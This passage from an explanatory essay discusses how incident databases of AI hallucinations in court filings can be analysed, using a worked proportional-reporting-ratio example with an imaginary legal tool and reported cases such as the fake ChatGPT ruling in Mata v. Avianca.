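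Even two independent lists could only estimate the number of written decisions that identify invented citations. Invented citations that no judge noticed can't appear on either list, so the estimate leaves them out. Finding them would require checking a random sample of filings.

### Comparing the mix of reports

Drug regulators have a similar problem. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but regulators don't know how many other patients had the same side effect and never reported it. Analysts often compare the share of each drug's reports that concern a particular side effect, rather than the number of reports. If 30% of the reports about one drug concern liver damage, but only 10% of the reports about other drugs do, the first drug deserves a closer look.

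The same calculation works for AI tools. Suppose a collection contains these reports about an imaginary legal tool called Tamarack and its rivals:

| | False quotations from real cases | Other errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamarack | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Other tools | 60 | 540 | 600 |

The proportional reporting ratio is the share of false quotations among Tamarack's reports divided by their share among the others:

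(30/100) / (60/600) = 3

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 2.0 to 4.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Popularity wouldn't explain it either, because if Tamarack had ten times as many users, it would tend to have ten times as many reports of both kinds, and the ratio would still be 3.

But the ratio doesn't show that Tamarack is less accurate than its rivals. Suppose the company fixes most of the other errors, so that reports of them fall from 70 to 20 while reports of false quotations stay at 30. False quotations would then make up 60% of Tamarack's reports and the ratio would double to 6, even though the tool makes fewer errors overall and no more false quotations than before.

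The comparison also assumes that people are equally likely to report each kind of error for every tool. A well-known case about Tamarack's false quotations could lead opponents to look for more of them. A high ratio is therefore a reason to test the tool, but it doesn't establish the tool's error rate.

Charlotin's database has the fields for such a comparison, but the tool field is mostly uninformative. In October 2026, only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers named a tool, and lawyers who name their tool may differ from those who don't. A comparison between lawyers and people representing themselves would work better, because the database nearly always records the type of party.

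### What these collections do well

Reported incidents reveal failures that few testers would think of. Bot Mutiny describes an English case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for a statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. A test of how often Copilot invents citations would not have revealed this problem.

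A collection can also disprove a broad claim. Some companies advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations. Pfefferkorn was able to identify the tool used in 34 cases, of which six involved a Westlaw tool and three involved a Lexis tool. In 2026 a US appeals court warned that the risk of hallucinations remains even with tools from trusted legal companies, in a case where a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, another Westlaw product. These cases don't show how often the tools fail, but they are a good reason for lawyers to check citations from any of them.

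Judges and lawyers can learn from how earlier cases ended. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a US appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Researchers can use the entries to design tests. Liu and colleagues, for example, based five kinds of citation error on real filings and planted them in 500 extracts from genuine briefs.

Tracking known fakes also helps stop them from spreading. When the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of ChatGPT's invented rulings to his decision as an example, Westlaw and Lexis copied the fake ruling's text into their databases, with links to the cases it cited, some of which were also fake. Within days they replaced the text with an unsearchable image without links. UNC Law Library reports that, as of June 2026, only one other court had cited the invented ruling, in a decision that disciplined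 a lawyer and described the danger of fake cases.
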